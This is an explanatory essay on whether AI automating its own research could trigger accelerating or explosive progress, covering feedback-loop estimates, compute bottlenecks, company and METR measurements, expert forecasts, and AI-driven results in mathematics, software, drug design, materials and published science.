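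Automation could even slow growth. If some steps in research still need people, and AI makes it easier for firms to take business from whoever invented a product, companies will have less reason to pay for human research. Aghion and colleagues find that growth could in principle stop.

### How several loops combine

Cunningham and colleagues give two rules for combining the feedback from software, chips and the wider economy. The strength of a single loop is the product of the elasticities at each step, and the strengths of separate loops add together. If 1 per cent more algorithmic efficiency makes AI 0.5 per cent more capable, and 1 per cent more capability produces 0.8 per cent more new improvements a year, that loop has a strength of 0.4. One weak step weakens its whole loop, but another loop can compensate.

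Davidson and colleagues' *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* similarly combines technological and economic loops, and its simulation reached a singularity within six years.

Three loops that are too weak by themselves can produce runaway acceleration together. In a simplified example, machines do all the research on software and chips, and the number of machine researchers depends on how efficient the software is, how much computing power a pound buys and how much money there is to spend.

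| Loop | Growth sustained by 1% growth in research effort | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| Software | 0.6% more efficient software | 0.6% |
| Hardware | 0.3% more computing power per pound | 0.9% |
| Economy | 0.2% more money for computing | 1.1% |

With software alone, progress slows down, because each 1 per cent increase in research effort sustains only a further 0.6 per cent. Better chips raise that figure, but not quite past the 1 per cent needed for acceleration. Progress accelerates once the economic loop, in which AI progress pays for more chips, is also included.

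This also explains why only 5 per cent automation outside software was enough in the simulation by Davidson and colleagues. A small contribution from other sectors can matter a great deal if software is already close to the threshold.

But adding the loops together hides how long each one takes. The hardware loop in the example would add almost nothing to research effort until the first new chip factories opened. Ord's argument about generation times also applies, since a true singularity within six years would require infinitely many rounds of improvement in that time. He doubts that anyone in the field expects a real quantity to reach infinity, and treats a singularity in a model as a sign that something the model leaves out must take over before that date. The simulation therefore supports the claim that growth could become very fast better than it supports any particular date.

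Loops can also combine across companies. In Burtsev's model, an improvement made at one laboratory can raise the productivity of another through published research, shared tools or staff who change jobs. Suppose each of two laboratories turns one unit of improvement into 0.7 units of further improvement for itself and 0.4 for its rival. Neither could sustain a runaway alone, because 0.7 is less than one, but together they turn every unit into 1.1. A regulator who tested each company separately could therefore miss a runaway in the industry as a whole.

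### Returns over a finite stretch

Measuring r above 1 for several years would provide evidence of a runaway, but not proof that it would continue, because, as Cunningham and colleagues warn, elasticities can change. Measuring r below 1 wouldn't rule one out either, since a better method of training AI could raise r later. More data wouldn't be enough to settle the question. Ord shows that whether growth reaches infinity depends on how progress relates to the level of technology at every level, including levels that nobody has reached.

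A ceiling on AI progress may be undetectable until AI is close to it. In the simplest S-shaped curve, growth slows in proportion to the share of the ceiling already reached. When AI is at 1 per cent of its ceiling, growth is 1 per cent slower than it would be with no ceiling. Measurements of AI progress are far too noisy to detect that difference.

A rising growth rate doesn't guarantee a singularity either. Many people would think one had begun if a measure of AI ability grew by 10 per cent in one month, 20 per cent in the next and 30 per cent in the one after. If the growth rate kept rising by 10 percentage points a month, the measure would rise about 310-fold in a year, but it would still be finite on every date.

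Ord also suggests watching how r changes over time, and how quickly and how far generation times can fall. He thinks governments might require the leading AI companies to report their generation times, especially for the main stage of training and for the later stage in which models learn by trial and error. These reports would show whether generation times were falling and might reveal a floor, but they could not show whether the times would keep falling fast enough for a singularity.

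Two processes each take a year to complete their first round. Round *n* takes 1/n of a year in the first process and 1/n^1.01 of a year in the second, so later rounds are slightly shorter in the second. After a million rounds, the first process has been running for 14.4 years and the second for 13.5, and a round takes about half a minute in both. The second will complete infinitely many rounds in about 101 years, but no finite time is enough for the first to do so.

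## How strong the feedback in AI research is measured to be

Nobody can measure r at levels of technology that AI hasn't reached, but researchers have estimated it from past progress. Their estimates weakly suggest that progress would accelerate if machines did all AI research, but that the help machines already give is not enough to cause this. Changing one assumption can reverse either conclusion.

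### What past progress implies about r

Estimating r requires measuring both research effort and the resulting gains in software efficiency. If a field's research effort doubles and its software becomes four times as efficient, efficiency has doubled twice for one doubling of effort, so r is 2. Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, made this comparison for computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models. They used the number of papers published in each field as a stand-in for research effort. For efficiency, they used existing estimates, which put the gain for language models at about threefold a year.

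Their central estimates of r run from 1.2 to 1.9, with language models the highest. The 90 per cent range for language models is 1.07 to 3.21, entirely above the threshold of 1. But the ranges for the other two fields, 0.73 to 2.09 and 0.38 to 2.71, extend well below 1, so progress there could well slow down rather than accelerate.

The ranges are wide partly because Ho and Whitfill had only an average rate of software progress for each field, not yearly figures. They started with a broad spread of possible values for r and used the data to narrow it. Ho had described this method with Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu in *Estimating Idea Production* (2024). Computer chess has much better data because researchers can follow the Elo ratings of chess programs over time.

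Cunningham and colleagues cite that earlier work as evidence that software progress does not sustain its own acceleration. This is compatible with an r above 1, because the evidence assumes a fixed number of researchers, and an r above 1 brings acceleration only if better software supplies more of them.

Counting papers is a crude way to measure research effort, and the ranges don't include the resulting error. Language models rely on residual connections, a technique that drew heavily on work in computer vision, so a count of language papers misses some of the effort behind them. If the missing research grew more slowly than what Ho and Whitfill counted, the true r is higher than estimated. But all the estimates come from years when computing power was growing very fast. Chan and colleagues warn that some apparent software gains may have depended on that growth, in which case r would be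 lower once a company stopped adding chips.

Ho and Whitfill also measured effort by OpenAI's spending and staff since late 2022. The company's computing grew about 3.7-fold a year and its staff 2.3-fold. They gave computing two-thirds of the weight because it took about that share of the research budget. By this measure, research effort grew about 3.2-fold a year while efficiency grew threefold, which implies an r of about 0.96. Switching from counting papers to counting one company's resources is therefore enough to move r across the threshold.

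#### Tenfold in a year and a half

Chan and colleagues used the estimates from papers to work out how quickly progress would accelerate under full automation. The average values across the three fields are 1.40 for λ, the exponent on research effort, and 1.01 for β, which measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. The difference is 0.39, so each doubling of efficiency makes progress 2^0.39, or about 1.31, times as fast, and the next doubling takes 76 per cent as long. Progress is ten times as fast after about 8.5 doublings. If the first takes 4.5 months, nine of them take

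4.5 × (1 − 0.76⁹) ÷ (1 − 0.76) ≈ 17 months

A year of progress at today's pace would then take about five weeks.

The 17-month estimate is much less certain than the value of r used to calculate it. A λ of 1.40 means that doubling the number of researchers multiplies progress by 2.6, but progress should less than double if researchers duplicate each other's work. Ho and Whitfill call such values unrealistic and hope that the ratio of λ to β is still about right. But the speed of acceleration depends on the difference between λ and β. If λ were 0.7 and β fell in proportion, r would stay the same and the difference would be half as large. The length of the first doubling is also questionable, since software that improves threefold a year takes 7.6 months to double in efficiency.

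| Assumptions | Time until progress is ten times as fast |
|---|---|
| λ of 1.40, first doubling in 4.5 months | 1.4 years |
| λ of 1.40, first doubling in 7.6 months | 2.4 years |
| λ of 0.70, first doubling in 4.5 months | 2.7 years |
| λ of 0.70, first doubling in 7.6 months | 4.5 years |

Even four and a half years would be a drastic change. The calculation is conservative in one respect, because it starts at today's pace and leaves out any sudden jump when millions of machine researchers begin work. Its biggest omission is the need for computers to test research ideas.

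### Whether computing power would hold research back

Cunningham and colleagues cite an Epoch AI estimate that only about 10 per cent of OpenAI's research computing in 2024 went on the final training of models it released. The rest went on experiments and other training. A company that automated its research without buying more chips would have far more researchers sharing the same machines.

Ho and Whitfill show how much this could matter with an example in which computing accounts for two-thirds of research effort and labour for one-third. Doubling the number of researchers with the same chips then raises effort by only 26 per cent, and every estimate of r in the feedback loop has to be divided by three. The range of 1.2 to 1.9 becomes 0.4 to 0.63, so progress fizzles out in all three fields.

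This assumes that better software doesn't let researchers run more experiments on the same chips. Whether it does depends on how large experiments have to be. If researchers can learn what they need from small models, a tenfold gain in efficiency lets them run ten times as many experiments. But if an experiment is informative only when it is, say, at least a hundredth the size of the leading model, a company that trains a model ten times as large needs experiments ten times as large too. More efficient software then doesn't allow more experiments, because it reduces the computing power needed for the experiments and the leading model by the same factor, and the company uses the savings to make both larger.

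In *Will compute bottlenecks prevent an intelligence explosion?* (2025), Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu examined how AI companies' use of researchers and computing changed as the relative prices of the two changed. The result depends on whether experiments can stay small or must grow with the leading models, which the data can't settle. If experiments can stay small, researchers appear able to substitute for computing, and a software explosion remains possible. If experiments must grow, researchers and computing are strong complements, and Chan and colleagues conclude from the results that software alone could not produce an explosion.

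Between those two cases, a shortage of computing would limit how much faster research could go without preventing a speed-up. *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* works through a standard economic formula in which an unlimited supply of superintelligent researchers makes software progress about 30 times as fast. The formula is the same one that Jones and Tonetti apply to the whole economy, and the limit again depends heavily on σ, the elasticity of substitution:

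| σ between researchers and computing | Limit if computing is half of research effort | Limit if it is two-thirds |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.3 times as fast | 1.2 times |
| 0.5 | 2 times | 1.5 times |
| 0.83 | 32 times | 7.6 times |
| 1 or more | none | none |

A 32-fold speed-up would pack decades of progress into a year and would count as an intelligence explosion in the looser sense, even though it has a limit, while a twofold speed-up would not. There is some reason to doubt the lowest values of σ, because computing per researcher has changed enormously over the history of AI. If computing and researchers were such poor substitutes, a shortage of one of them should have almost halted progress. This argument is weaker if researchers need experiments close to the size of the leading models, because companies have never been able to afford many of those.

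#### Gains that need scale

Hans Gundlach and colleagues give another reason for concern about computing in *On the origin of algorithmic progress in AI* (2025). According to Cunningham and colleagues, Gundlach's team found that better methods of initial training raised efficiency about 2.5-fold a year for the largest models but only 1.5-fold for small ones. Over seven years, that compounds to a 610-fold gain for the largest models and a 17-fold gain for small ones. For example, the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, helps much more when a lot of computing power is available.

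If the best discoveries help only larger models, machine researchers with a fixed supply of chips would soon have good ideas they couldn't fully use. They might also have trouble finding those ideas. Josephson reports in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* that the improvements that add most to large models' abilities also take the most computing power to discover and check.

Cunningham and colleagues offer an explanation that is more favourable to the possibility of a software explosion. Companies expected to have more chips every year, so they looked for methods that work well with more chips. Similarly, car makers who expected petrol to get cheaper every year would have put little effort into economical engines, and their lack of progress would not show that such engines are impossible. Automated researchers with a fixed supply of chips would have good reason to look for methods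 suited to it, but nobody knows how many such methods there are to find.

Ho and Whitfill think experiments could reveal more about the strength of this feedback than further statistics on old papers. For example, a company could randomly assign different computing budgets to its teams and compare how much they discover. It could also test how often methods that work in small models still work in large ones. The second test gets expensive with leading models, which only a few companies can afford to train.

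### The loop as it is now

At present machines do only part of AI research, so a better model adds less to research effort than it would under full automation. Cunningham and colleagues estimate how much it would have to add for acceleration to sustain itself. They measure AI capability on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), and their condition is

r × (ECI points gained from efficiency) × (research effort gained from each ECI point) > 1

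Cunningham and colleagues set r at 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both grown about threefold a year. The second number, 6.5, comes from comparing models' scores with the computing power used to train them, and it means that a tenfold gain in efficiency adds about 15 points. There is almost no evidence on the third number, so they work out what it would need to be. Since 1 ÷ 6.5 is about 0.15, each extra point would have to raise research effort by about 15 per cent.

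A one-point gain takes about 15 per cent more efficiency, which, with an r of 1, takes about 15 per cent more research effort. The loop sustains itself only if the better model adds at least that much effort. For example, Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Claude Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would have met the condition if switching from 4.7 to 4.8 had made its research 15 per cent more productive.

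Cunningham and colleagues estimated how close companies are to self-sustaining acceleration using a survey in which Anthropic's staff said that Claude made them about four times as productive. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025 with its first coding agent. If AI gave engineers no net help then, a fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9 per cent a point. Multiplying by 6.5 gives a loop strength of about 0.6, a little over half of the threshold for self-sustaining acceleration. To reach the threshold, staff would have had to become roughly ten times as productive.

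Both tests use the same r. Chan and colleagues assume that, under full automation, 1 per cent more efficiency adds 1 per cent to research effort. By this calculation, it adds at most 0.6 per cent today. So if r is 1.9, as the paper counts suggest for language models, today's loop could already be slightly above the threshold.

#### How much the inputs could change the answer

Estimates of software progress differ a great deal. Cunningham and colleagues use threefold a year, but they also list estimates of 3.5-fold and tenfold that count every stage of training. METR's 2026 survey of technical workers, meanwhile, found much smaller self-reported gains than Anthropic's, between 1.4-fold and twofold. If research effort is still growing threefold a year, these figures give the following loop strengths:

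| Yearly gain in software efficiency | Staff 1.4 times as productive | Twice as productive | Four times as productive |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 0.14 | 0.28 | 0.56 |
| 3.5-fold | 0.16 | 0.32 | 0.64 |
| 10-fold | 0.29 | 0.59 | 1.18 |

Only the most generous combination exceeds 1, and there is good reason to think it is too generous. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely an overestimate. The figure also covers only people's own work, and research needs computing too. If labour is a third of research effort, making staff four times as productive raises total effort only 1.6-fold, and the loop strength falls from 0.56 to 0.19.

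Research effort has probably also been growing faster than threefold a year, which would make r lower. Epoch AI reported in November 2026 that Anthropic's spending on computing was growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold. It also changed how it calculates the ECI that month, so the 6.5 and the 16 points may need revising.

The 9 per cent may, however, understate the current return, because it is an average over more than a year and the help that researchers get from AI seems to have grown mostly towards the end. If the whole fourfold gain came with the last eight of the 16 points, each of those was worth about 19 per cent, which is above the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues agree that the return is rising, and Chan and colleagues think newer systems are probably approaching the threshold. In a research note for METR, two of the researchers who made the calibration call it "very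 loose" and say they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

### What companies report and what trials find

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) claims that AI is already speeding up its own development. By May 2026, Claude was writing over 80 per cent of the code that went into the company's software, and Fortune (2026) reports that its engineers were producing about eight times as much code per quarter as before 2025.

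Code is an input to AI research, and more of it isn't always better, since an agent may write 200 lines where a good programmer would have written 20. If research effort really had risen eightfold, algorithmic progress should be about four times as fast, assuming a λ of 0.7. On Cunningham and colleagues' figures, the best ECI score would then rise by nearly 40 points a year, compared with about 17 at the usual pace of software and hardware progress.

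The actual rise has been close to the usual pace, at about 14 points a year since September 2024, according to Epoch AI's figures of September 2026. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* finds a clear acceleration in several measures, but the acceleration coincides with the arrival in 2024 of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Agents did not yet write most of the code at that time, and the acceleration may be limited to fields such as programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer. Research done with the newest agents may not have reached finished models yet, so these scores can't rule out a recent change.

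Another of Anthropic's measures is closer to research itself. The share of its AI research and development that Claude carried out with only high-level human supervision rose from about 1 per cent early in 2026 to 26 per cent in August. The increase is large, but Anthropic used its own models to do the rating. The share is also a poor measure of pace. By Amdahl's law, if Claude did a quarter of the work instantly and people did the rest as before, research would be only a third faster.

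In July 2026 OpenAI reported that the share of its research computing used to run coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. A share can't exceed 100 per cent, so it must have started below 1 per cent. Companies don't usually devote scarce computing to tools they think are useless, so the growth is fairly good evidence that OpenAI's researchers value the agents, but it doesn't measure how much more they discovered with them.

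#### Measuring the work instead of asking about it

People are poor judges of how much AI helps them. In a randomised trial METR ran in early 2025, experienced programmers worked on software projects they knew well, with AI tools allowed for some tasks and forbidden for others. They took 19 per cent longer with the tools, but afterwards believed the tools had made them about 20 per cent faster.

The tools of early 2025 were far worse than today's, so the slowdown is out of date. But people misjudged their own speed, which is still a reason to distrust surveys, including the one behind the fourfold figure. METR researchers also found in 2026 that many code changes that pass the tests in SWE-bench, a popular programming benchmark, are not good enough for a project's maintainers to accept.

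In July 2026 METR published a test of what happens when a company spends more on agents, which is close to what the feedback loop requires. The task was to shorten the training of NanoGPT, a small language model that programmers compete to train as fast as possible. METR estimated that human contributors cost about $2,500 for each 1 per cent increase in speed. Agents found their first improvements much more cheaply, but their progress almost stopped after a few thousand dollars of spending. The estimate for agents comes from a single run, and results might be better with a different agent or task.

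*An apple picking model for AI R&D*, by Tom Cunningham and Manish Shetty, compares this pattern to picking apples. Agents quickly pick the apples they can reach, and adding more agents helps little until somebody brings a ladder. The paper contrasts improvements made with AI with deeper ones that people made. One of the human contributions, a new training method called Muon, cut the training time by 21 per cent in October 2024, from 31.4 minutes to 24.9. If agents behave like this in AI research generally, running 20 million copies would be worth much less than one would expect from the number, and better models would matter more than cheaper ones.

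Naam was harsher in *Where's the 'intelligence explosion'?* (September 2026), where he read OpenAI's results on its real research tasks as flat. OpenAI's November figures make that reading hard to defend, because the share of two- to four-hour tasks that agents finished on their own had doubled since March. Naam's doubts about the effect on AI progress are better founded, since agents can finish more tasks without making discoveries faster.

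Other assessments from the autumn of 2026 agree that full automation has not arrived. In October, David Owen and Lynette Bye of Epoch AI asked whether AI could automate AI research and answered "Not yet, but it will claim otherwise". FutureSearch, a forecasting company, notes that Google's documentation for its new model, Gemini 4 Argon, lists the company's thresholds for automating and accelerating AI research as not reached. FutureSearch gives about a 30 per cent chance that Google will report crossing one of these thresholds by the end of 2027.

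### What experts expect

In *Automation of AI R&D* (2024), David Owen interviewed AI researchers about which parts of their work machines might take over. They thought engineering would be easier to automate than coming up with ideas, which fits what has happened since. Most also predicted that AI research would speed up significantly once models could solve the engineering tests of the time. Models now pass most of the coding tests from 2024, but the ECI shows no comparable jump in pace. The researchers may have underestimated how much of their work those tests left out.

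In a pilot study in August 2025, METR asked experts and superforecasters for a more precise forecast of how likely it was that growth in effective compute, which combines computing power and software efficiency, would become three times as fast by 2029. The median expert gave this a 20 per cent chance and the median superforecaster 8 per cent.

Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, is much more confident about automation. He told Axios' *Behind the Curtain* in May 2026 that there was a more than 60 per cent chance that an AI model would fully train its successor by the end of 2028. He can see evidence that outsiders can't, but he also works for a company whose value depends partly on such expectations.

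Clark and the forecasters in METR's pilot were predicting different events. A model could train its successor without help but take as long as people do, and AI research could become three times as fast while people still chose the problems. The forecasts conflict only if one accepts Chan and colleagues' calculation that a threefold speed-up follows about a year after full automation. Anyone who accepts both that calculation and Clark's date should put the chance of a threefold speed-up by the end of 2029 at roughly 60 per cent. The forecasters' much lower figures imply that in 2025 they expected later automation, weaker feedback, or both.

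## Whether faster AI research means faster invention in other fields

AI research could become three times as fast while new drugs and batteries kept arriving at the same rate. An AI company can often tell within hours whether a software change worked, but a drug company may wait ten years to find out whether a molecule works.

### Narrow and broad capability

In the model by Cunningham and colleagues, only narrow capability, which improves AI algorithms, feeds back into AI research. Algorithmic efficiency can therefore accelerate without any acceleration in the broad capability that the wider economy needs.

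Suppose a 1 per cent gain in efficiency raises the yearly output of new improvements by 1.2 per cent. Efficiency then accelerates, because 1.2 is above the threshold of 1. But suppose the same gain also makes later efficiency gains 0.3 per cent less useful for broad capability. In the model, the figure for broad capability is then 1.2 − 0.3, or 0.9, which is below 1, so broad progress slows down even though AI research speeds up.

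Weak links can also slow AI research itself, because agents won't speed up every part of it equally. Cunningham and colleagues expect agents to help most with work that is easy to check, such as making a finished model run faster, and less with designing new kinds of network.

The main reason to expect uneven progress is that answers are easier to check in some fields than in others. Companies need easy checking to train models by trial and error, and it also makes a system useful even when it usually fails. If an agent solves a problem once in twenty attempts, a hundred attempts will almost certainly include a solution. An automatic check can pick out the solutions using only computing time, but without one, somebody has to read a hundred plausible answers to find about five good ones.

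Cunningham and colleagues admit that their clean division is a strong simplification. Much of mathematics and programming is also easy to check, so a "narrow" acceleration would reach well beyond AI companies. It might spread even further, because an agent trying only to raise benchmark scores could discover a way for models to learn from very few examples, which would help in almost every field.

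### Mathematics

Checking a proof takes almost no effort if mathematicians write it in Lean, a programming language in which a computer rejects any step that doesn't follow. AI has improved faster in mathematics than in almost any other field. GPT-5 found published solutions to ten problems from a list associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős, which the list's keeper had missed. The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened* explains that OpenAI staff wrongly described the problems as unsolved when they announced the result in October 2025.

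Eleven months later, OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) made a much stronger claim, presenting a solution to one of the seven problems for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million each. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow, and the proof shows that a smooth flow can develop a singularity in finite time. According to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems*, an unreleased model found the proof in about 88 hours, and translating it into Lean and verifying it took another 17 hours.

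Mathematicians believe the result is correct, but they have had trouble with the 166-page paper. In October, a team led by Anders Hansen at Cambridge showed that the Lean code doesn't match the written proof. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that Hansen thinks the code contains a different solution from the paper's.

The problem had been open for about 90 years, but AI may have brought the solution forward by far less time. Martin Hairer, a mathematician in Lausanne, told NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026) that everyone had expected this to be the next prize problem to be solved. Two of the people working on it, Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge, accused OpenAI of accessing their data and using their ideas, which the company denies.

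#### The 722 manuscripts

On 6 October, OpenAI published 722 more manuscripts by an unreleased model. The Indian Express' *OpenAI releases 372 groups of math results from unreleased frontier AI model* reports that the company had given the model about 4,000 problems, and that the average result took as much computing as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro. The manuscripts form 372 groups of results, or about one for every eleven problems. A success rate like that is useful only if attempts can be checked quickly, because a mathematician who spent a week on each of 4,000 attempts would need 77 years.

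The manuscripts were written faster than they have been checked. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reported that OpenAI withdrew the three within a day because of a sign error. OpenAI also revised 14 others. In late November, about 42 per cent of the main results had a Lean version, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the manuscripts to be correct or fixable, but thinks some proofs contain errors, possibly serious ones.

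OpenAI says nearly every paper came from a single prompt to a single agent. According to Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*, Sutherland told *Scientific American* that people should treat this claim as unverified until they can use the model themselves. He also wants the company to publish the problems the model failed to solve, which would show how its successes differ from its failures.

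#### Proofs that nobody understands

Two later claims are even harder for people to follow. On 26 October, OpenAI announced that a model had proved half of another prize problem by showing that the Yang–Mills theory used in particle physics is mathematically sound. Five physicists OpenAI had asked to assess the claim said on 10 November that they were satisfied. Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* reports that they checked that the roughly million-line Lean code states the right problem. They don't claim to fully understand the 1,147-page written proof, which remains unpublished.

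On 20 November, Alpöge, who works at Anthropic, announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about how prime numbers are distributed. In Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems*, he admits that he doesn't yet fully understand the parts Claude worked out. Lean, a proof checker, confirms only that the code proves the statement at the top of the file, so somebody has to check that this statement is the Riemann hypothesis. Hindustan Times' *Prime-number puzzle & fluid equations* says specialists have certified the proof, but the other article says nobody outside the team has yet reported making that check, so the proof's status is unclear. James Maynard, an Oxford mathematician, puts the chance that it is correct at 98 or 99 per cent.

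These results strongly support the argument for copying researchers, at least in mathematics. The Yang–Mills proof extends methods that Tadeusz Balaban developed in the 1980s. Edward Witten, a physicist who helped write the official statement of the problem, told Mint that "if there had been ten Balabans, this would have been done by the 1990s".

They are much weaker evidence about the pace of invention, because proving a theorem doesn't by itself produce a technology. Witten doubts that the proof will change how physicists work. Buckmaster thinks that a deeper understanding of the Navier–Stokes equations could improve models of turbulence and aircraft lift, but mathematicians say OpenAI's proof hasn't given them that understanding. New algorithms could be useful sooner. OpenAI also claims to have disproved a widely believed limit on how fast computers can solve certain hard problems, though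 experts are still working out what that means in practice.

### Software

A program can test whether code runs correctly, but not whether anybody wants it. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) followed more than 100,000 programmers on the code-sharing site GitHub as they adopted AI tools, and compared each with a similarly active programmer from a year earlier.

| Programmers' output | After adopting all three generations of AI tools |
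|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times as much |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests (changes submitted for review) | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases (finished versions) | 1.3 times |

The gain shrinks at each step towards something people can use. Demirer and colleagues attribute this to the work people still do, such as reviewing changes and deciding what to release. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI's output and human effort, close to the 0.3 that Jones and Tonetti assume between tasks in the whole economy. At that value, the weak-link formula applies almost fully.

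A 30 per cent rise in releases would still be a substantial increase in the pace of invention if the extra releases were worth having. App store figures give some reason to doubt that they are. Demirer and colleagues found more new apps in most of the four marketplaces they studied, but total use of new apps in the first three months after release didn't rise in any of them. A growing share of new apps had almost no users. Many of these apps may be bad, or people may need longer to discover the good ones.

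Programmers in the study chose when to adopt the tools, so even careful matching can't rule out that they adopted them when they were about to get busier. The study also omits software that companies write for their own use, which includes most of what AI companies do with their agents.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) examines one company whose chief technology officer told engineers in June 2025 to use AI to double the number of pull requests they completed each month. By April 2026, the company had nearly reached the target. A programmer's output rose by only about 12 per cent when they started using AI, then kept growing with months of practice. Extra working days accounted for at most a fifth of the gain.

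Review then became the bottleneck. Each reviewer handled about twice as many changes, and people increasingly approved them without comment. The company responded by having programs review more changes than people did. The share of changes that programmers later had to undo stayed flat, so there was no obvious loss of quality. This is encouraging for optimists, because the company partly automated the bottleneck within months. However, it gave its staff unlimited use of AI tools, and He and colleagues regard its results as closer to an upper bound than to the average. The gains were also concentrated in newer code and barely present in old code.

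### Biology and medicine

Biologists usually check ideas by experiment. In September 2026, Reuters reported Anthropic's announcement that Claude had helped discover a novel enzyme system. *The New York Times* then reported, in *Did Anthropic's AI really make a scientific discovery on its own?*, that a group in Copenhagen had studied the system for four years and shared its findings with Claude. If the group is right, Claude may have contributed less than the announcement suggested. The dispute is partly about credit, but it also affects estimates of how quickly AI can make discoveries, because the group's four years of laboratory work would count towards the time this one took.

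Drugs provide a better measure, because companies record when each stage begins and ends. One of the best-documented cases is rentosertib, which Insilico Medicine developed for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs. Insilico used AI both to choose the protein to target and to design the molecule. The table compares rentosertib's progress with the typical times in *How to improve R&D productivity* (Paul, Mytelka and colleagues, 2010).

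| Stage | Typical time | Rentosertib |
|---|---|---|
| Design of a drug candidate | 4.5 years | about 1.5 years |
| Laboratory and animal safety tests, then first tests in people | 2.5 years | a little over 2 years |
| Phase II, smaller trials in patients | 2.5 years | about 1.5 years for one small trial |
| Phase III, large trials | 2.5 years | not finished |
| Approval and launch | 1.5 years | not reached |

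AI shortened the design stage by about three years, or somewhat more if one counts the search for the protein, which the typical figure leaves out. The later stages took about as long as usual. Saving three years out of 13.5 makes the whole process about 29 per cent faster. If AI could design a drug instantly and nothing else changed, the process would be only one and a half times as fast.

Rentosertib also shows why the later stages are hard to skip. *A generative AI-discovered TNIK inhibitor for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis* (Xu et al., 2025) reports its phase II trial, which treated 71 patients for 12 weeks. Patients on the highest dose could breathe out 98 millilitres more air at the end than at the start, while those on a placebo lost 20. This is promising, but each group had fewer than 20 patients, so a few unusual ones could have produced much of the difference. Only a larger and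 longer trial can show whether the drug slows the disease.

Better design could also reduce the number of drugs that fail. About nine in ten drugs that enter human trials never reach the market, so raising the success rate from 10 to 30 per cent would triple the number of new drugs without any extra trials. Jayatunga and colleagues (2024), in *How successful are AI-discovered drugs in clinical trials?*, found that 80 to 90 per cent of AI-discovered drugs passed phase I, a higher rate than usual. About 40 per cent passed phase II, much the same as for other drugs. Phase I mainly tests safety and phase II gives the first real evidence that a drug works, so the early figures suggest that AI helps design safer drugs but does not yet make them much more likely to work. The sample is small, especially for phase II.

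### Materials

In *Scaling deep learning for materials discovery*, Merchant and colleagues (2023) used Google DeepMind's GNoME to predict about 380,000 new stable crystals. Other laboratories had independently made 736 of them, or about one in 500. This is good evidence that some of the predictions are right, but those laboratories did not need GNoME to make the crystals.

A robotic laboratory in Berkeley called A-Lab tried to make predicted materials. Szymanski and colleagues (2023) reported that in 17 days it had made 41 of the 58 it attempted. *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis* (Leeman and colleagues, 2024) re-examined the measurements and concluded that the laboratory had discovered no new materials. Many of its products seemed to be known compounds whose atoms were arranged less neatly than predicted. The robots had worked fast, but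 the program that identified their products had made mistakes that an experienced chemist might have caught.

Microsoft's MatterGen designs materials to have a chosen property. In one test, researchers asked it for a certain stiffness, made one of its designs and found that the stiffness was within about 20 per cent of the target. The chemist Mikkel Juelsholt later argued that chemists had already described the material in 1972 and that it was in MatterGen's training data.

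Engineers also have to test a new material after making it. Testing whether a battery material survives 1,000 charges takes 500 days if they charge and discharge it twice a day. They can speed this up by running the battery harder or hotter, but then they have to show that it wears out the same way it would in normal use.

### AI in published science

Individual cases can't show whether AI speeds up science as a whole. *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus* (Hao, Xu and colleagues, 2024; published in *Nature* in 2026) examined 41.3 million papers from 1980 to 2025 in biology, medicine, chemistry, physics, materials science and geology. The researchers trained a language model to recognise papers that used AI and tested it against experts' judgements. They found about 311,000 such papers, 0.75 per cent of the total.

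Hao and colleagues found that scientists who used AI published three times as many papers a year as those who didn't, and received almost five times as many citations. Junior scientists who used it began leading research projects 1.4 years sooner. People who adopt new tools early may already be more ambitious or better funded. Hao and colleagues still found an advantage when they compared scientists with similar early careers, but that comparison can't remove every difference between them.

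The AI papers covered a narrower range of topics. Hao and colleagues represented each paper as a point in a mathematical space, with papers on similar topics close together, and measured how widely equal-sized batches spread out. Batches of AI papers spread 4.6 per cent less than batches of other papers. Scientists who followed up AI papers also engaged with one another's work 22 per cent less. The most likely reason for the narrower range is that AI needs data, so researchers use it on topics where data is already plentiful.

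A difference of 4.6 per cent is small, and it doesn't show that science has become narrower overall. If AI lets researchers write extra papers, those papers can cluster together without displacing anyone else's. The finding is more worrying for the future, because inventions sometimes come from new fields, which often have little data. But most of the papers used older kinds of AI, and Hao and colleagues call their results for language models preliminary.

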